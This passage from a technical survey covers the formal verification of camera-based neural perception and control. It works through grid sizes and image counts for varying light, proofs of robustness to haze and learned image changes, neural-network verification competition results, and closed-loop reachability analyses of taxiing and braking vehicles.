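For TaxiNet, we take H = 40, the length of two of Watson and colleagues' blocks, and L = 0.37, the gap between the network's heading accuracy in bright and dark images, assuming both sets contain the same mix of states. This gives H·L = 14.8. If we test only the two ends, the bound gives no information about the middle, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

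To keep the difference within 0.01, every θ must be within 0.01/14.8 = 1/1,480 of a tested level. Each tested level covers that distance on both sides, so the range from 0 to 1 needs 740 levels. The risk at any θ would then be at most the highest risk at a tested level plus 0.01. Using the exact bound instead of the simpler H·δ would save only three levels.

However, 0.37 is the lowest value of L consistent with the measured accuracies. It is the average rate of change over the whole range, and accuracy could change faster in one part of the range. If the entire change happened steadily within a tenth of the range, L would be 3.7 and an even grid would need 7,400 levels.

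The figure is also an average over states. Watson and colleagues report the counts of four outputs for some states. From those counts alone, the distance between the bright and dark output distributions is about 0.50 for an aircraft that is centred and straight, and 0.74 for one that is straight but left of the line. With L = 0.74, the grid would need 1,480 levels.

The proof only requires the commands to be equal, though, and when the aircraft is left of the line, the most common misreading still produces the correct command. The distance between the command distributions is about 0.11 in that state, but it is still 0.49 when the aircraft is centred. If no other state had a larger distance, about 980 levels would be enough.

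Adding parameters increases the number of cells much faster. With three parameters, such as brightness, fog density and the sun's direction, 740 levels of each give about 405 million cells. This assumes that L still limits the total change when all three vary at once. If each parameter can add its own 0.37, the grid needs 2,220 levels of each, or about 11 billion cells.

### The number of images

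Each tested level needs its own table of output probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency measured in n independent images differs from the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Estimating one probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes 738 images. With 15 states, each level needs 11,070 images.

Finite lists also grow quickly when conditions combine. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested how well object detectors recognise a stop sign in a driving simulator. They varied cloud, rain, fog and two angles of the sun, each at three levels, with four degrees of obstruction in front of the sign. This gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. If a taxiing system had as many conditions, it would need more images than the 740 lighting levels do:

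| Conditions to cover | Number of tables | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Bright and dark | 2 | 22,140 |
| One continuous parameter | 740 | 8.2 million |
| Combinations from a finite list | 972 | 10.8 million |
| Three continuous parameters | 405 million | 4.5 trillion |

An engineer can shorten a finite list by leaving out combinations that never occur, and the proof needs no assumption about what happens between the entries. But some combinations that do occur are severe. In one scenario with cloud, rain, fog, darkness and a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, the detectors' average confidence passed the required 0.75 only when the car was 11 to 12 metres away, and the car needed 25.55 metres to stop.

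The image counts are too low for a proof. An error of 0.05 in the output distribution at every step could change the risk over 40 steps by as much as 0.87, so a grid designed for a tolerance of 0.01 would be pointless. Matching that tolerance would require an error per step 200 times smaller, and Hoeffding's inequality would then require 40,000 times as many images. Other methods need fewer images when a probability is close to 0 or 1, but collecting them would still take far more effort than the computation.

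The 95% confidence also applies to each probability separately, and 15 outputs, 15 states and 740 levels give 166,500 probabilities. For all the estimates to be within 0.05 at once with 95% confidence, engineers would need 3,143 images per state at each level instead of 738, or about 35 million in total. Images taken moments apart may not be independent, in which case they would need even more.

### When testing the worst end is enough

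If the risk falls steadily as the light improves, the darkest level is the worst, and engineers can test its 11,070 images instead of all 8.2 million. If one of three parameters behaves like this, the grid shrinks from 405 million cells to 548,000. To use this shortcut, engineers have to show that the network's errors increase as conditions get worse, and that the vehicle's risk increases with those errors.

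Some evidence for the first comes from fog. Vassilev and colleagues found that the confidence of one detector, YOLOv8, fell at each step as fog density rose from 0 to 33% to 67%, for all four degrees of obstruction. But this result is averaged over the other weather settings and covers only three densities, and TaxiNet's trouble with shadows shows that light can behave differently from fog.

The effect of distance can be irregular too. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) assume that a car is safer when it is further from an obstacle, which made their model checking about ten times faster. They call this a heuristic because a slightly closer car may see the obstacle better. But being closer does not always improve detection. In one of Vassilev and colleagues' scenarios, on a rainy night with the sign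 partly hidden, the detectors' average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres.

Spel and colleagues give an automatic test for the second condition. Their program ranks the states by the probability of reaching a target, such as the error state. It then checks whether raising the parameter always moves probability towards higher-ranked states, or always towards lower-ranked ones. If so, the risk can only move in one direction as the parameter rises. If not, the answer may be "unknown", because proving monotonicity in general is at least as hard as the verification problem it is meant to simplify. Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025), in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, speed up such checks by merging states that have the same probability of reaching the target whatever the parameter's value.

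Disproving monotonicity is much easier, since three test points can be enough. In another of Spel and colleagues' examples, the probability of reaching the target falls from 0.79 to 0.75 as the parameter increases from 0.3 to 0.5, then rises to 0.91 at 0.9. An engineer who plans to rely on the worst end of the range should therefore test several levels in the middle first. Results that fit the expected order make monotonicity more plausible but don't prove it.

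### Sharing data between levels

Measuring each lighting level separately is wasteful if neighbouring levels give similar results. Engineers could instead fit a smooth curve for each output probability, using images from the whole range. Fitting curves with a few coefficients each takes far fewer images than estimating 740 separate tables.

The saving depends on the true probabilities following a curve of that shape. If 738 images of one state are spread evenly over the range, only about 15 fall within a glare peak that is 0.02 wide. A simple curve would treat the errors in those 15 as noise. The engineers need either a physical reason to rule out narrow peaks or extra images wherever they suspect one.

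*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows both the value and the risk of a shared model. The paper uses a Bayesian neural network, which represents its own uncertainty, to turn a perception system's output into a set of states the car might be in. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set. In simulated driving in different weather, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made journeys only 2.8% longer on average. The paper attributes the remaining 12 violations to errors in the learned sets. A proof that relied on those sets would have been wrong in the same cases.

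### A tighter bound for each cell

The H·L bound is pessimistic because it treats the two imaginary aircraft as if one of them fails whenever they separate, but an aircraft can often recover from a wrong turn. Over 40 steps, TaxiNet's worst-case risk from the nominal start is 0.52 higher in the dark than in bright light, while the bound allows a difference of 14.8. If the risk changed at a steady rate, 27 lighting levels would be enough, instead of 740.

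We can't assume a steady rate of change without data from between the two lighting levels, but we can calculate how sensitive a particular chain is to small changes in its transition probabilities. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) does this with a function that gives the effect of those changes on the probability of reaching a target.

Another approach is to write the transition probabilities as formulas in θ. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, survey methods for such parametric Markov chains, in which the formulas are usually polynomials. Suppose, for example, that TaxiNet's table at every light level were the straight-line blend

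P_θ = θ·P_bright + (1 − θ)·P_dark.

The risk over 40 steps would then be a polynomial in θ of degree at most 40, and a computer could easily bound its maximum over the whole range without a grid. But dusk images may violate the blend assumption.

For larger chains, the formula for the risk can become too long to handle. In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) replace each transition's polynomial with the range of values it takes over a cell, which gives an interval Markov model. In their worked example, the true maximum probability of reaching the target is 17.5%, but the interval model gives 29.4% because it lets transitions that share a parameter vary independently. Proving that the probability stays below 20% by splitting the cell requires checking at least six interval models. If the steps that depend on the same parameter are combined first, one interval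 model is enough.

Their method also handles polynomials that rise and fall, so it could cover a glare peak if the formulas included one. In general, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. But according to Jansen and colleagues, it can be solved in polynomial time when the number of parameters is fixed, which is encouraging for models with one or three parameters. All of these methods need the formulas as input, and for a camera and a neural network, the formulas have to come from data or from a model of how the images form.

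### Light that changes during a run

So far, θ has stayed the same for all 40 steps. The overlap argument also works when θ changes, with each step contributing its own δ. If the lighting level changes by at most v per step, then after t steps it is within t·v of its starting value. Summing L·t·v for t from 0 to 39 gives 780·L·v, or about 289v.

For a proof at a fixed level to stay accurate to 0.01, v can be at most 0.000035 per step. At one step per second, the light would have to take about eight hours to go from dark to bright. A passing cloud changes the light much faster than that, so a verifier has to model the change.

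One way to model changing light is to make the light level part of the state. With 740 levels and 15 aircraft states, there are 11,100 combinations, a small number for a model checker. At each step, the light can move to any level within the limit on how fast it changes, with some allowance for rounding. The model checker works backwards from the last step, choosing the most dangerous permitted move each time, so it never has to list every possible sequence. The tolerance of 0.01 still holds because the true level is always within 1/1,480 of a tested one. The result is somewhat pessimistic because the model allows the light to change in whatever permitted way is most dangerous for the aircraft's current position.

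A limit on how fast the light changes can rule out many lighting sequences. If θ changes by at most 0.005 per step, a run that starts at θ = 1 stays at or above 0.8 for 40 steps, so the high error rates in the dark don't affect it. But the limit has to hold everywhere on the route, and the shadow of a terminal would break it.

Some interval methods already allow for small changes in light. The technique in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) gives each state its own copy of the parameter and takes the worst value in each state. The bound for a cell therefore also holds when the light varies within that cell from one step to the next, but not when it moves into another cell.

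### What a proof over a continuous range needs

The calculation leads to six requirements:

1. Engineers need a parameter space, the region Θ, in measurable units. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the dominant factors because finding all of them is difficult. If brightness is the only parameter, two equally bright images can still differ because one contains the aircraft's shadow. The output probabilities are then not determined by θ, and the proof fails at its first assumption.

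2. They need a justified bound on how much the output probabilities can change between samples. Differences between tested levels only show that L is at least a certain size. An upper limit has to come from somewhere else, such as the physics of the camera or an analysis of the network itself.

3. They need data from across the range, with the true position and conditions recorded for each image. More images from the two ends cannot replace images from the middle.

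4. They need a model of how fast θ can change, including any sudden jumps.

5. If the proof covers only part of the range, the vehicle needs an estimate of θ while it is running, with a known error. Suppose that the aircraft is safe only for θ of at least 0.4, its light meter may be wrong by 0.05 and is four steps late, and the light changes by up to 0.005 per step. The meter must then read at least 0.47. If the aircraft cannot stop during a 40-step run, the reading at the start must be at least 0.67.

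6. They need a verifier that can reason about infinitely many values at once. The program by Akinwande and colleagues, for example, calculates bounds for whole cells of values, but it leaves a cell unresolved when those bounds are too loose to prove safety. The vehicle may be safe there or not, so engineers have to analyse the cell more finely or keep the vehicle out of those conditions.

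## Haze and learned image changes: proofs about single images

Verifiers can already cover a continuous range of strengths of an image change without a grid, one photograph at a time. An engineer supplies a clear image with a known label and a rule for changing the image. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the correct label at every strength of the change up to some limit. The rule can be a formula, as for haze, or a second neural network that has learned the change from examples.

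### Changes that move pixels in a straight line

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, gave an early method for verifying networks under changes in brightness and contrast, and when the picture is moved or resized. For brightness and contrast, they replace each pixel value x with μx + ν, where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. Because the photograph is fixed, x is a known number and the new value is linear in μ and ν. Their version of local robustness requires the network to give the same label for every permitted μ and ν.

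They also show why a limit on pixel changes is a poor substitute. In their example, a brightened picture of a handwritten digit is 17.16 from the original, while a copy with random noise is only 16.02 away. Any limit that allows the brightened copy therefore also allows the noisy one, although it is less clear that the noisy copy should keep its label.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied the same idea to haze. Their formula mixes each pixel x with a fog colour C:

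x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

The number ε is the density of the haze. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid block of the fog colour, C. The formula can be written as x + ε(C − x), so each pixel moves at a constant rate from its original value x towards C as ε increases. An image of 32 by 32 colour pixels has 3,072 values, but haze moves all of them along one straight line, so ε is the only unknown.

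This suits the networks that most verifiers handle best, which consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, a) for an input a, so it either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. As ε increases, the outputs of such a network follow a finite number of straight segments, so the verifier can cover infinitely many values of ε by checking each segment.

Paterson and colleagues use a solver called Marabou to check whether any ε between 0 and a limit p makes some wrong label score at least as high as the correct one. If Marabou shows that none exists, the network is correct for every ε up to p. Otherwise it returns an ε that produces a counterexample, which an engineer can inspect.

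### Two pixels and one neuron

Suppose that an image has one bright pixel, 0.9, and one dark pixel, 0.1, on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and that the fog colour is 0.7. In haze the pixels become 0.9 − 0.2ε and 0.1 + 0.6ε. The network has a single ReLU neuron, which subtracts the dark pixel and 0.2 from the bright one:

h = max(0, 0.6 − 0.8ε).

It answers "sign" when h is above 0.1, which is correct for this image. To prove that it does so for every ε up to 0.5, the solver looks for a failure in two cases:

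- If the neuron is on, a failure needs 0.6 − 0.8ε ≤ 0.1, so ε must be at least 0.625.
- If the neuron is off, 0.6 − 0.8ε ≤ 0, so ε must be at least 0.75.

Both cases contradict ε ≤ 0.5, which completes the proof. With a limit of 0.7, the first case has solutions, and any ε from 0.625 to 0.7 gives a counterexample.

At ε = 0.5, haze raises the dark pixel by 0.3. If each pixel could change by up to 0.3 in either direction, the image could become (0.6, 0.4), and h would be 0. The network is therefore robust to this much haze but not to arbitrary changes of the same size.

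A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Solvers avoid most of them by first bounding each unit's input. In the example, 0.6 − 0.8ε is at least 0.2 when ε is at most 0.5, so the unit is always on and the solver can skip the second case.

### What sampling can miss

With one neuron, h can only fall as the haze thickens, so a single test at ε = 0.5 would have been enough. Two neurons can behave less simply. Let v = 0.1 + 0.6ε be the value of the dark pixel, and suppose that the network answers "sign" when

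0.02 − max(0, v − 0.22) + 2 × max(0, v − 0.25)

is positive. This score is 0.02 in clear air, falls to zero at v = 0.24, and becomes positive again above v = 0.26. The network therefore fails for ε between 0.233 and 0.267, and tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 would all miss it.

DeepCert's faster mode, which only runs tests, would also miss this failure. It starts at ε = 0.5 and, if the network's answer is correct there, tests only thicker haze, so it would report that the network withstands almost any haze. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot guarantee correctness at lower haze levels. But when they compared tests with proofs on 30 traffic-sign images and two small networks, both methods gave the same threshold for every image. Narrow failures may therefore be uncommon in networks like these, but agreement on 30 images is still compatible with such failures in nearly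 one image in ten.

The same experiment compared haze with the usual measure of robustness, the smallest change to individual pixels that causes an error. These are three of the images:

| Image | Pixel change, network A | Pixel change, network B | Haze ε, network A | Haze ε, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

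For image 4, network B tolerates larger pixel changes than network A but less haze. For image 114, the two networks tolerate equally large pixel changes, but A tolerates twice as much haze. An engineer who chose a network for foggy roads by its resistance to small pixel changes could easily choose the wrong one.

Proofs up to very high ε can be misleading. In separate tests, the two most accurate networks classified one of the seven speed limits correctly at almost any haze level, because they also output that speed limit for a plain block of fog colour. With a proof up to ε = 1, this would count as perfect robustness, although the sign is no longer visible. The limit p should therefore be based on how much of the sign a camera can still record.

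### Haze and physical fog

Uniform haze treats every pixel alike, whereas real fog hides distant things first. In fog of constant density, the light from an object at distance d weakens by a factor of e^(−βd), where β measures the density. Fog-coloured light replaces what is lost, so a pixel becomes

x′ = e^(−βd)x + (1 − e^(−βd))C.

This is the haze formula with ε = 1 − e^(−βd). If everything in the picture is at the same distance d, as it roughly is in a closely cropped picture of a road sign, the proof applies exactly to haze. For a sign 20 metres away, a proof up to ε = 0.5 covers β up to 0.035 per metre, or visibility down to about 86 metres if visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. For a sign 40 metres away, the same proof covers visibility only down to 173 metres.

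A similar substitution works for DeepCert's contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), which is not linear in ε. Setting a = 1/(1 − ε) turns it into 0.5 + a(x − 0.5), which is linear in a. The formula also clips values to [0, 1], which ReLU units can represent.

No substitution makes the whole image linear when its parts are at different distances. Suppose the sign is 20 metres away and the trees behind it are 100 metres away. If a fraction t of the light from the sign gets through, the fraction from the trees is t⁵, so when the sign keeps half its contrast, the trees keep only 3% of theirs. The image therefore moves along a curve as the fog thickens, which a solver for linear constraints cannot represent exactly.

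One workaround is to give each pixel its own ε. That covers the curve, but it also admits impossible images in which the trees are clear and the sign is hidden, and the network may fail on those. A more accurate method divides the range of t into short intervals and encloses the curve between straight lines in each. Between t = 0.5 and t = 1, a single straight line differs from t⁵ by up to 0.29, while ten equal intervals reduce the difference to about 0.006. The verifier must then solve ten problems instead of one. It also needs the distance to the object in every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Paterson and colleagues accept that realistic haze needs more complex models.

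### Learning the change from examples

Some image changes have no convenient formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, give the example of varying amounts of snow on a street sign. To handle such changes, they train a generative network on pairs, each containing a clean image and a changed version of it.

The generator G takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns a changed image. Different values of z produce different versions of the change, such as more or less fog. The possible lists form the generator's latent space. Two further networks supply a centre μ(x) and a scale σ(x) for each image, and the set of images to cover is

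S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

The set of changed images contains every image that the generator can produce from a latent vector z in a ball of radius δ. Wu and colleagues feed the generator's output directly into the classifier f, so that the two form one larger network. For a fixed photograph x, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants and only z is unknown. The verifier has to prove that the joined network outputs the correct label for every z in the ball, so nobody has to describe the set of changed images pixel by pixel.

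### Replacing curves with straight lines

Solvers built for ReLU units cannot handle the joined networks exactly, because image generators usually end in sigmoid units. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), is an S-shaped curve that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues' generators have one sigmoid for every output value, or 784 for a small grey image and 3,072 for a small colour one.

Verifiers can instead enclose each curve between two straight lines, which gives an *abstraction* of the network. The abstraction allows everything the real network can do and some things it can't, so any property that holds for the abstraction also holds for the network. But a counterexample found by the solver may be one that the real network could never produce.

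Wu and colleagues use such false counterexamples to improve the abstraction. Suppose the input to a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The curve rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and the straight line between these points serves as the lower bound. At an input of 2, the line is at 0.741 but the true output is 0.881, so the solver might return a counterexample in which that input gives an output of 0.75. The program checks this against the real curve, finds that it is false, and replaces the line with two segments that meet at (2, 0.881). This rules out the false counterexample, and the solver runs again.

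The loop ends when the solver proves the property, finds a real counterexample or runs out of time. The program refines only where a false counterexample appears, which keeps the problem small because most of the curves' detail is irrelevant to any one proof. It adds at most 30 new bounds in the first round and doubles this limit in each later round.

In one set of tests, Wu and colleagues looked for the largest δ they could prove for each of 100 correctly classified images, allowing 20 minutes per attempt. For fog on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a quick method without search reached an average of 0.219. Searching without refinement raised this to 0.273, and adding refinement raised it to 0.287. For shear, a slanting distortion, the three averages were 0.104, 0.139 and 0.157 for one pair of networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Refinement raised the averages by much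 less than the search had. The largest fog proofs took an average of 141 seconds with refinement and 34 seconds when searching without it.

The type of change affected the results far more. This table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which they proved the classifier correct:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
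| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs: brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Photographs: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The classifier may still be right about an image that has no proof, because the verifier may have run out of time. The rows are also hard to compare, since δ has no physical unit. The same δ may mean a slight rotation or a large change in brightness, and the scale σ(x) varies from image to image. Even for the same classifier, the average provable δ for fog fell from 0.287 to 0.194 when Wu and colleagues used a different generator. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a proof up to δ = 0.2 at what visibility, in metres, the network is safe. The previous section required a measurable range of this kind.

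Training also made a large difference to how many answers could be proved. On digits at δ = 0.1, Wu and colleagues could prove 62.4% of a conventionally trained classifier's answers, and 86.6% when training added examples of the shift. Accuracy on clean images was similar, at 97.9% and 97.2% respectively. Both proof rates are for generated images, so they do not show how much the extra training would help with real ones.

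### What verifiers solve now

Both methods are several years old, and verification tools have improved since. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared these tools every year since 2020 and still uses a benchmark based on Wu and colleagues' work. Each of the benchmark's 72 problems connects a generator that models shear to a digit classifier, and concerns one fixed image. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

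The benchmark's 72 problems have become too easy to separate the best tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that three tools solved all of them in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that six did in 2026, each with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. One of the six, Vibecheck, came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, solved 61 problems.

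Its networks are small, with between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters. The next table compares it with other image benchmarks, giving the result of the highest-scoring tool on each:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a learned shear | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 |
| Generated images of an obstacle on the road | 0.5 to 68 million | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
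| CIFAR-100 photographs, small pixel changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs, small pixel changes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 178 of 200 |

The obstacle benchmark is the closest to learned perception in a car. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the tools check that the estimate is close to the true value. Each problem covers only a small range of distances and surroundings.

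The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In 2025 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It solved only 125 of 200 about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, partly because the organisers of that benchmark had removed the easy cases. Difficulty also depends on the size of the image change, and some of the VGG16 problems alter only a single pixel, so these results do not show that a tool could verify VGG16 over a wide range of fog.

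Verifiers can also be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

### A proof is only as good as the generator

A faster verifier cannot correct a bad description of the shift. If a generator trained on light fog never produces dense fog, a proof about its images does not apply to dense fog, however large δ is. In the extreme case, if a generator ignored z and returned the original image, every correctly classified image would be easy to prove robust.

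Wu and colleagues call this an obvious limitation of their method, but say that a failed proof yields a counterexample an engineer can inspect. If the counterexample is a realistic foggy photograph, the problem is in the classifier, and if it doesn't look like something a camera would record, the problem is in the generator, which may need more training data in that part of its latent space. They add that a successful proof still covers a large class of images.

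This is a good argument for using the method to find faults, but a weaker one for trusting a successful proof. A successful proof produces no counterexample to inspect, and a proof is more likely to succeed when the generator leaves out the difficult images. To catch such omissions, engineers would have to test the generator separately, for example by checking whether it can reproduce real foggy photographs that were not in its training data.

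Wu and colleagues cite a result that, if training goes well enough, then with high probability each real changed image lies within a small distance β′ of one that the generator can produce from a ball of some radius α. A proof for real images would therefore need δ to be at least α, and would also have to allow for a small error in every pixel, of a size that depends on β′. The set S(x) doesn't allow for this error, so a real photograph just outside it could still be misclassified.

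The experiments also leave this question open because a computer program produced the changed images, including the fog, and the generators learned to imitate its output. Using a program made it easy to obtain exact pairs of clean and changed images. Such pairs are harder to obtain on a real road, where the traffic and light change by the time fog arrives.

### Other images and whole vehicles

With either method, each proof starts from one clean image. If DeepCert proves that a network reads a photograph of a sign correctly at every haze level up to ε = 0.5, the proof does not cover another photograph taken a metre closer.

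Engineers could use proofs about single images to put a statistical limit on the network's error rate. For the taxiing aircraft, they could collect 738 independent clear images in each of the 15 states and try to prove each image for the whole range of haze. In any one state, the share they failed to prove, plus 0.05, would be an upper limit on the error rate at every haze level in the range, with at least 95% confidence. This takes 11,070 images, compared with 8.2 million for the grid of 740 levels in the previous section. It needs fewer because it assumes a formula for haze instead of a limit on how fast the network's behaviour can change. At five minutes a proof, roughly the average time limit in the shear benchmark, one computer would need up to 38 days, and several could share the work.

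The limit would still apply only to conditions like those in the clear images. If none of them showed a wet taxiway, it would not cover haze over a wet taxiway. It could also overstate the failure rate at a given haze level, because it counts an image as a failure if the network errs at any level, and different images may fail at different levels.

It would also be an open-loop result. A closed-loop proof requires the verifier to produce each new image from the vehicle's latest position, but neither the haze formula nor Wu and colleagues' generator takes position as an input.

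## Image generators in the control loop: proofs about camera-guided vehicles

For closed-loop proofs, researchers join an image generator, the perception network and the controller into one network. Its only inputs are the vehicle's state and a few latent variables, which account for differences between images taken from the same state. The pixels are intermediate values inside this network, so a verifier can work with three or four inputs instead of hundreds or thousands.

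### Early generators for lanes and taxiways

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a generator on 10,000 simulated images of a lane marking. The generator's inputs were the camera's distance from the marking and angle to it. A second network used the generated image to estimate the distance, and a solver tried to prove that the estimate was within 0.25 metres of the true value.

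They divided the distances and angles into 400 cells. In 208 hours, the solver proved 218 of them correct, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no conclusion on 126. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can recreate it on a road. In a second experiment, they added a latent variable for the width of a break in the marking. With a looser tolerance of 0.5 metres and a different perception network, the solver proved 89 of 242 cells correct. Both results are open-loop because no car moves in response to the estimates.

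Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed the closed-loop control of a taxiing aircraft with an image generator in place of the camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two latent variables, and produces an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image. They divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could command across all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The equations of motion then give a rectangle of possible next states, and every cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as reachable.

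They repeated this from all starting positions within 10 metres of the centreline and headings within 10 degrees of its direction. After 16 seconds, the reachable cells had shrunk to a small region around the centreline, and the aircraft could not leave it afterwards. This worst-case guarantee holds for every image the generator can produce.

### How bounds loosen from step to step

A verifier can fail to prove that a safe vehicle is safe because its bounds grow at every step. Suppose that an aircraft is at most 1 metre from the line, its network misjudges this offset by at most 0.1 metres, and the controller corrects half the estimated offset at each step. If x is the true offset and e is the error, the next offset is

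x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

The aircraft is then at most 0.55 metres from the line after one step, and it ends up within about 0.1 metres.

A simpler verifier might bound the correction separately. It finds that the correction is between −0.55 and 0.55 metres, and adds this range to the range of offsets. The result allows an aircraft 1 metre to the right of the line to move another 0.55 metres to the right, although the controller would never command that. The error then compounds:

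| Steps | Bound that keeps the link between offset and correction | Bound that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 m | 1.55 m |
| 2 | 0.33 m | 2.38 m |
| 5 | 0.13 m | 8.25 m |
| 10 | 0.10 m | 63.3 m |

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found this one-step error in the method of Katz and colleagues, as well as a multi-step error that comes from rounding each set of reachable states outwards to whole cells. Starting from one cell of the taxiing model, the original method gave 55 reachable cells after two steps. Keeping the link between state and command reduced the count to 40, and analysing both steps as one network reduced it to 25.

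Rounding reachable states to whole cells can be enough to make a proof impossible. Cai and colleagues also introduced a braking benchmark, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle. Each cell covers 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 metres per second of speed. A car in the slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds. If that takes it just over the edge of its cell, the method adds the whole next cell, 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. One step of braking is not enough to rule out the slowest speeds, so the same thing happens at the next step. The set of reachable states eventually extends to the obstacle, even for a car that starts 60 metres away and has almost stopped.

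Analysing one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Analysing three steps at a time verified 2,669, and simulations found crashes from another 3,463, which left 38.7% undecided. When the controller acted five times a second instead of 20, the car crashed from slightly more cells, but the undecided share fell to 3.5% because there were fewer steps at which to round. A higher share of verified cells therefore does not necessarily mean a safer car.

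### A generator that takes the sun's altitude

Akinwande and colleagues used the same braking benchmark to test an image generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, which they call a stochastic world model. For the colour version of the benchmark, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead.

The generator's first layer turns the car's state into a coarse pattern of 4 by 4 pixels, and three further stages each double the resolution. The sun's altitude z enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel h of the pattern:

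(1 + γ(z))h + β(z).

The functions γ and β are linear apart from a constant term. The car's state therefore determines the geometry of the scene, and the sun changes its appearance. The generator has 28,591 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train. Standard verifiers can bound all its other layers, and a standard method encloses the product γ(z)h between flat surfaces.

This simple design limits which lighting effects the generator can reproduce. The altitude enters at two points with no nonlinear layer between them, so for a fixed state, each pixel is a quadratic function of z passed through an S-shaped curve. As the sun rises, the pixel's brightness can therefore switch between increasing and decreasing at most once. It would have to switch more often if two separate shadows crossed the pixel. Shadows matter here because one caused TaxiNet's afternoon errors.

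### Five analyses for each cell

The program applies up to five analyses to each of the 10,000 starting cells:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 runs from random states in the cell with random latent values. If any run ends in a collision, the program marks the whole cell unsafe.
2. Forward analysis calculates ranges of distance and speed that contain every possible run, one step at a time. It verifies the cell if the car must have stopped before the lower bound on distance reaches zero.
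3. Refinement adjusts the straight-line bounds and splits an undecided cell into smaller ones, usually no more than 36 but 144 in three cases. All of the smaller cells have to pass.
4. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Backward analysis starts from the collision states and calculates which earlier states could lead to them. If the forward ranges at some step contain none of those states, the cell is safe.

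The forward bounds build on a method from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) for controllers that receive the exact state. The method represents all the steps as one graph, which preserves the links between states at different times.

The first two rows of the results below use the grey-image generator that Cai and colleagues released, and the third uses the new colour generator:

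| Images | Analysis | Verified | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program has not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided colour cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor). They do not claim that the proofs account for every rounding error in the computer's arithmetic.

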